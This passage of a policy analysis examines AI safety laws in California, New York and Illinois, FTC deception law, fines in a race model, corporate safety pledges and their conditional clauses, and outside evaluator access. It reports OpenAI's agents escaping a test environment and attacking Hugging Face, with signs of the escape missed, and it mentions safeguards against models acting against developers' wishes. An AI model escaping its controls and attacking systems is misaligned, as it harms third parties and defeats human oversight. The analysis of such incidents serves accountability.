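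Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The penalty section in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2026) sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Violations include failing to publish a required document, report an incident, or comply with the company's "own frontier AI framework". Only the state's Attorney General can sue.

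New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes the same approach. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. An earlier version allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amendment cut these maximums to $1 million and $3 million, closer to California's limit, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

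The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, defines a large developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The developer's framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the measures the developer takes in response, the use of outside assessors, and the risks of using models inside the company before release. The developer must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and its reasons within thirty days.

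New York's law also deals with several problems from the pledge models:

- **Detection.** A developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers also send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential, so the state may notice a breach that rivals can't see.
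- **False accusations.** The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, but exempts statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith.
- **The enforcer's budget.** A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services administers the law, and large developers share its costs, as signers do in Han's model of institutional incentives.

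Neither the RAISE Act nor SB 53's penalty section lets rivals or customers sue. In the race model, a wronged competitor can punish a cheat directly, but under these laws it depends on the Attorney General to act. Private plaintiffs have to use other laws. After hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, a class action against OpenAI relied on a California computer access and fraud statute, according to Duball.

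Illinois was the first state to require outside audits as well. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026 according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), or on 7 July according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The maximum penalties are the same as New York's, and again only the Attorney General can enforce them. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its framework and audit requirements begin on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

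The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, according to Carahsoft's *IL AI Safety Measures Act*, a vendor's guide to the law. These rules fill two of the gaps in the White House Accord. But the developer hires the auditor, so it can still choose a lenient one.

In all three states, an auditor or the Attorney General compares a company's conduct with a standard the company wrote. This gives careful companies a reason to make vague promises, because a promise to run outside tests before every release is much easier to break than a promise to "consider" them. New York requires frameworks to cover certain subjects, but a company can cover them all and still commit itself to little. It can also weaken its framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons.

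State laws have changed the consequences of breaking a published safety framework. New York's legislature noted that the major developers had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily, as an industry practice. Many of them had promised to do so in Seoul, but there was no penalty for breaking that promise. A company that ignored its framework in 2024 risked embarrassment, but since January 2026 it has risked a lawsuit from California.

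### When a broken promise counts as deception

Federal law has no equivalent duty, but the FTC enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive practices under Section 5 of the FTC Act. Under the agency's 1983 policy statement on deception, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC presumes that express claims and claims about safety are material.

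If a company's website says that outside experts test every model before release, and the company then releases one without such a test, the statement is false and anyone who chose the product because of it has a reason to complain. A promise about the future is a weaker basis for a complaint, because a company that meant its promise at the time and announced a change before acting on it has a good defence. The company might also argue that ordinary customers never read its technical safety documents and so could not have relied on them.

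The FTC has often applied this rule to promises about privacy. In 2011 it accused Facebook of telling users that they could keep information private and then repeatedly allowing others to see it. Facebook accepted an order to change its practices and paid no fine. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its revenue in the previous year, after the FTC accused it of breaking that order.

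That sequence is typical, because the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the agency couldn't use its usual route through the courts to recover money for consumers. A penalty that starts with the second breach may deter a company that handles its users' data for decades, but it would do little in a race that a developer can win with one breach. New York's and California's bans on false statements about safety allow a penalty for a first violation.

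On 30 September 2026, Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* that an official had confirmed an industry-wide FTC inquiry. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. An inquiry doesn't mean the agency has found a violation, and little is publicly known about which statements or practices it is examining.

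The agency's position is also awkward. Duball points out that when Trump listed the authorities that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, is one of four officials in charge of the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October to coordinate federal policy. According to Crowell & Moring, the group will consult AI companies, among others, and report within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027. Ferguson will therefore advise on AI policy with the companies' help while his agency investigates them.

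David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, has argued that securities law already gives the Accord some force because it would penalise companies that fail to fix problems found by their internal controls or auditors. The argument has some merit for companies with outside shareholders, who could claim that a company misled them about its safety. Anthropic had already filed a prospectus for a public share offering when it signed the Accord. But securities law protects investors from losses caused by false or missing information. Safety advocates told Reuters that such laws can be used only after harm has happened. A company may also look for an auditor that will find fewer problems if it expects the findings to become evidence in a lawsuit.

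### How close any of this comes to the model

Consumer law has the same structure as the pledge model. A company chooses whether to promise anything, an outside institution can act if it breaks its promise, and the rule doesn't apply to companies that promised nothing. But consumer law lacks a serious penalty for a first breach, and it gives companies a reason to promise less.

Of the arrangements companies have signed, the EU Code comes closest to the model's "voluntary to join, punished if broken". Signing is optional, and an institution with real powers checks the signatories. The main difference is that this institution can also fine non-signatories, so the Code works more like a blanket sanction with an easier route for those who sign. It could therefore over-regulate races in the low-risk zone, but it also covers harm to people outside the race. The state laws reverse the model by requiring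 large developers to make a promise but letting them choose most of what it contains.

The payoffs in the race model give a rough idea of how large a fine would have to be. At a disaster risk of 0.6, compensation had to exceed about 13% of the prize before honest signers had the advantage over cheats. The same threshold applies to a fine that an institution collects from every cheat, assuming it catches them all and they can pay. At that rate, a $1 million fine is large enough only if the prize is worth less than about $7.5 million, and a $3 million fine only if it is worth less than about $22 million. Companies with revenue above $500 million compete for larger prizes. New York's original maximum of $30 million would have been too small for any prize above about $220 million.

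The EU's maximum fine is 3% of turnover, so it grows with the company. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, it would be $600 million, 600 times California's limit for a single violation. But it would reach 13% of the prize only if the prize were worth less than three months' revenue, and the winner of a race for a whole market would expect much more than that. A smaller fine is enough when the cheat faces a greater risk of disaster. At a risk of 0.75, the fine only has to reach about 2% of the prize, so the EU's maximum would be enough for a prize worth up to about a year and a half of revenue.

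Fines for several violations could add up to a larger sum, and a company may fear a public court case more than the fine. The Commission's power to withdraw a model is probably a stronger deterrent than either, because it takes away part of the prize and so would still work late in the race. But a withdrawal order applies only in the European market, and a developer that cut corners to win elsewhere would keep the part of the prize outside Europe.

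## Whether companies keep their pledges, and the exceptions they write in

A fine can deter a company only if somebody can show that the company broke its promise. Nobody was responsible for checking whether companies kept most of the AI pledges they have made since 2023, and many are worded so loosely that a company could hardly break them. Several companies have also written exceptions into their safety policies that apply if a rival is less careful.

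### What the scores measure

Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the 2023 commitments into a detailed rubric and used it to score sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The sixteen were the fifteen earlier signatories and Apple, which joined in 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

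The six highest scores, all at least 60%, went to the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, so the other ten companies can't have averaged more than about 47%. The weakest area was the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero there.

These scores measure how much companies disclose, which is only a rough guide to whether they kept their pledges. A company that guards its weights well and says nothing about it gets the same zero as one that leaves them exposed, and companies have good reasons not to describe their security measures in public. Wang and colleagues mostly blame the design of the commitments, because nobody set up a way to monitor them. Two years on, they found that what the companies had done was highly uncertain from public information.

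The Seoul commitments are easier to check because they came with a deadline. Signatories promised to publish their safety frameworks by the next AI summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies later joined the original sixteen. In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, counted twelve of the twenty companies (60%) with a published framework. The count doesn't measure how thorough the frameworks are.

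The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, grades companies on their safety practices in general. In its December 2025 index, the best grade among eight companies was a C+, and none got above a D for its plans to keep far more capable systems under control. These low grades are evidence of weak practice but not of broken promises, because few of the companies had promised anything specific on the subject.

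### Clear breaches and arguable ones

The clearest breaches are missed deadlines. In February 2025 xAI published a draft safety framework and said a revised version would follow within three months, but it did not publish the revision until August. Outsiders could see the delay without access to xAI's systems, and the company faced no penalty.

Google's case is less clear. In 2023 it promised to publish reports on significant new models, covering their capabilities, limits and safety tests. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published a first, short safety document about three weeks later. Google said that the March version was experimental and that the documentation would come with the full release. In August sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was meeting them and that outside testers,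 including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined the model. The delay seems to defeat the purpose of the promise, since the public could already use the March version, but Google can defend it on the promise's wording.

The first allegation under California's SB 53 also concerned the wording of a company's pledge. In February 2026 the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI had chosen to treat the model as a "High" risk for cyberattacks. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring extra safeguards at that level in case a model acts against its developer's wishes. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous, that the rule applied only to models that can also work alone for long periods, and that it had complied with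 the law.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an essay on the 2025 revision of that document, had already argued that the revised version "isn't much of a commitment", partly because it doesn't specify how sure the company has to be that its safeguards work. Outsiders will find it hard to prove a breach when the company that wrote the rule also explains what it meant. The race model doesn't include this problem.

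Companies have also started to separate the promises the law can enforce from the ones it may not reach. Anthropic says in a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it deals with laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* similarly covers legal duties, while its Preparedness Framework still sets out the company's own approach, including where that goes further than the law. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, has criticised Anthropic's compliance framework as the weaker of its two documents and for having no binding provisions on the use of models inside the company.

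If the state can penalise a company only for breaking its compliance document, the more ambitious promises outside it are as voluntary as they were before SB 53. It is unclear whether this defence would work, since the law also forbids false statements about catastrophic risk, wherever the company makes them.

### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. He alleges that OpenAI's promises about safety and security are deceptive and that it knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he also says the company missed or ignored signs that its agents were escaping the test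 environment, although it had assured the public that it tested them under strict controls. He describes the attack as one of 80 known incidents.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has found in its own systems. He pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published since July and to its stronger safeguards.

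CBS News reports two claims, public nuisance and a violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law. Neither is brought under SB 53, which affects the size of the penalty. Bonk (2026), in *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, reports that the state wants $2,500 per violation. If each of the 80 incidents counted once, the total would be $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI, though a court could count violations differently. Bonta also wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct. Such an order would be much closer to the penalties that work in the race model, because it would take back part of the prize.

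### From a promise to pause to a conditional one

Some companies' safety policies let them do less if a rival does less. Anthropic's is the most closely watched, because the company changed it in February 2026.

Anthropic's earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund, two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, note in their commentary *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy matched levels of capability with required precautions and included a commitment to pause.

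Version 3.0 of the policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide part unilaterally because of the dilemma in the race game, which it calls a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation hadn't yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

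An appendix then lists what Anthropic promises in relation to competitors:

| Situation | Promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | It will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
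| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | It will match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay until it can |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | It will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay |

Version 3.0 contains no promise to delay in any other situation. In July 2026, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* added that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the table doesn't cover, though a promise only to consider pausing is very hard to break.

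Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Others think the earlier policy always depended to some extent on what rivals did. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant disputes this, arguing that the old text was clearly presented as unconditional and that the change is therefore massive.

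A footnote in the old policy allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent measures and so posed a serious risk to the world. In that case Anthropic would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Otherwise the promise to delay still applied. Under version 3.0 it applies only if one of the listed conditions holds, so Anthropic is no longer bound when the evidence about rivals is unclear.

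Anthropic announced the change and made it before the old promise had forced it to stop, so it didn't secretly break a rule in force. But it withdrew the promise because keeping it might have become burdensome, and a commitment is meant to hold in that situation. A signer in the race model can't withdraw this way, because it is bound by the penalty once it has signed. According to Anthropic's own list of versions, it replaced the February text on 2 April, 29 April and 26 May, and the July version is the fifth policy in about five months. The board approves changes, and the company has to publish each new version by the date it takes effect, but nobody outside the company has to agree.

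### How OpenAI and Google word the condition

OpenAI's condition is older. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risk landscape had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that it didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards more protective. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause when the revised framework came out.

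The last of those limits probably matters most. If it means "more protective than the rival's", OpenAI can't have weaker safeguards than the least careful developer, but it can weaken its own as that developer does. The clause also gives OpenAI no reason to strengthen its safeguards when a rival does, whereas Anthropic promises to match careful competitors.

Google DeepMind wrote the least specific exception. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it described some of its precautions as recommendations for the whole industry, because they protect society only if every relevant developer takes them. The company said its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, but it didn't specify how many others or by when.

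All of these conditions have a sensible reason. A developer that stops alone may give up its influence without making anyone safer, and its managers might not follow a policy that ignored this. The conditional pledger in the race model follows a similar rule, but the companies' clauses are weaker.

### The company as judge

In the race model, the condition is whether the other developer signed, which both know before the first round. Under the companies' clauses, the condition is how careful a rival is, and the company itself judges that. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information it needs and will have to use its "best judgment".

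A company deciding whether a rival is reckless also has a financial interest in the answer. In the race game, a developer gains by treating a careful rival as reckless whenever the disaster risk is below about 0.67, so this judgement is least trustworthy in the lower part of the dilemma zone. An honest company could misjudge a rival this way without noticing its own bias.

Uncertainty alone can also release a company from its pledge. Anthropic promises to match its competitors only if it has strong evidence about every competitor with highly capable models. Suppose there are five such competitors, all of them careful, and Anthropic has an independent 80% chance of getting strong evidence about each. The chance of getting it about all five is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%.

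Two companies with clauses like this could also get stuck, because each promises to be careful once it has seen that the other is careful, and neither has to go first. In this they are more like the copiers that start UNSAFE than like conditional pledgers, which recognise each other by their signatures. Unlike those copiers, though, these companies keep some precautions whatever their rivals do. Anthropic, for example, promises to maintain at least its current protections against chemical and biological misuse.

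Anthropic's promise to delay while it is ahead has no counterpart in the race model, where developers start level. The game still suggests how large a lead would have to be. A SAFE leader with R steps to go beats an UNSAFE rival that is L steps behind only if

L > (s − 1)R.

At s = 1.5, the lead has to be more than half the remaining distance. With 30 steps to go, a lead of 16 is enough and a lead of 14 isn't. A company that applied this test could delay only near the end of the race or with a long lead, and would have to stop delaying once its lead fell below that threshold. So the promise commits the company to little. It could still be valuable, because a company with a long lead near the finish is the one about to build the most dangerous system.

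Anthropic has some internal checks on how it uses these clauses. If it goes ahead with a risky model partly because rivals pose similar risks, it must publish an analysis of the competition and explain how this affected its decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an internal oversight body, must then approve the risk report, which otherwise needs approval only from the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy. For some highly capable models, an outside reviewer must also comment. Rivals would see the reasoning only after the decision, but having to publish it may make a company slower to use such a clause.

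### Anthropic and OpenAI open their doors to evaluators

During 2026 developers also tried to get each other to match specific measures. The employees' July statement on competitive pressure committed no company to anything. Amodei's essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), went further. It called for a slower pace and also said that Anthropic would unilaterally let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to that of its employees. Sam Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would do so too.

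The two companies carried this out differently.

| | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October | 16 November |
| Who | Six METR staff, with company computers and office space | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, on pilot projects (six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo) |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Set separately for each assessment, without the internal messaging system |
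| Publication | No veto on findings; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public | Varies; Apollo can publish what staff tell it only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and a Reuters report carried by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, describe Anthropic's arrangement. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. METR's access is the exception at Anthropic. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing part of the August risk report, has a lower tier of access and needs the company's approval to publish.

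OpenAI's version drew more criticism. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that the assessors have "very narrow scopes" and that only two of them seem able to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It also said assessors can ask to speak to staff it hasn't already approved.

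Mowshowitz reviews the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). He thinks the four organisations are good choices but their access is nothing like an employee's. METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour, but will instead study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions). Transluce can't publicly share results from models that OpenAI uses only internally. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently dismissed see the programme as a retreat from Altman's promise.

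Mowshowitz observes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI presents the projects as support for the White House Accord. They may well satisfy the Accord, which includes much less than Altman asked for.

Altman set no date for his promise of "employee-like access" and never defined the term, so OpenAI can say that it has made a start. But under Anthropic's arrangement with METR, six people have desks and broad access, which plainly makes them nearer to employees than OpenAI's assessors, who can't read the company's messages. By December 2026 OpenAI had matched the idea of Anthropic's offer but not its terms. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic hasn't fully kept its own promise either, because both companies have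 intellectual property to protect and neither gives the complete access it described.

### Slowing down alone

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) is suspicious of Amodei's call for the industry to slow down because Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Karpf objects to letting the companies police themselves.

The race game partly supports the suspicion. Its pledges work between developers that start level, who then share the prize. If one developer is already ahead and both switch to SAFE, the leader takes the whole prize and the follower gets only its share of the market. A follower has no reason to sign on those terms unless it also fears the disaster, and it does much better if the leader slows down alone. This is a problem even if Amodei's motives are unselfish, because rivals will see the same payoffs either way.

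Anthropic also showed little sign of slowing down in the autumn. METR reported on 5 November that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. METR's review began earlier in the year and was still under way when Amodei published his essay, so it is better evidence of the acceleration that alarmed him than of his response. Anthropic redacted much of the report, partly, McCandlish said, to avoid showing others how to speed up.

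On 30 November Amodei announced his own response in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic had postponed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January 2027. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report on the essay, puts the delay at six weeks or more and says the company is using the time to better protect its model weights and improve its models' alignment. Small-scale internal research continues. The company has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than a hundred others.

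Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei describes these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments, and says that no incident prompted the delay. Because the company acted alone, it avoided the antitrust risk of a joint slowdown. But nobody outside Anthropic can easily check the delay, because only the company knew the original plan. If Anthropic led by more than six weeks, it could also stop for that long without losing first place, so the delay is weaker evidence of its willingness to sacrifice than the same delay by a second-place company would be.

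Anthropic is also testing a rule that, for 14 days after it finishes training a model that raises the frontier, it won't use that model for research aimed at making the next generation more capable. Security and safety research can continue if the company judges the model safe for internal use. The rule is meant to give human researchers time to study a new model before it helps build its successor.

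Amodei wants the law to impose a similar wait of 60 to 90 days on every frontier company, so Anthropic's voluntary wait is between a sixth and a quarter as long as the one it would accept as a common rule. A company that trained four such models a year would keep its newest model out of capabilities research for 56 days a year under the voluntary wait and 240 to 360 days under the legal one. Few companies would accept the legal wait unless their rivals had to as well. Amodei seems to agree, since he writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution" and compares the rules he wants to those for aircraft and medicines.

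The six weeks end in January 2027, and Anthropic says it will delay further if its safety and security measures aren't good enough by then. The company itself will decide whether they are, as with its promises about competitors.
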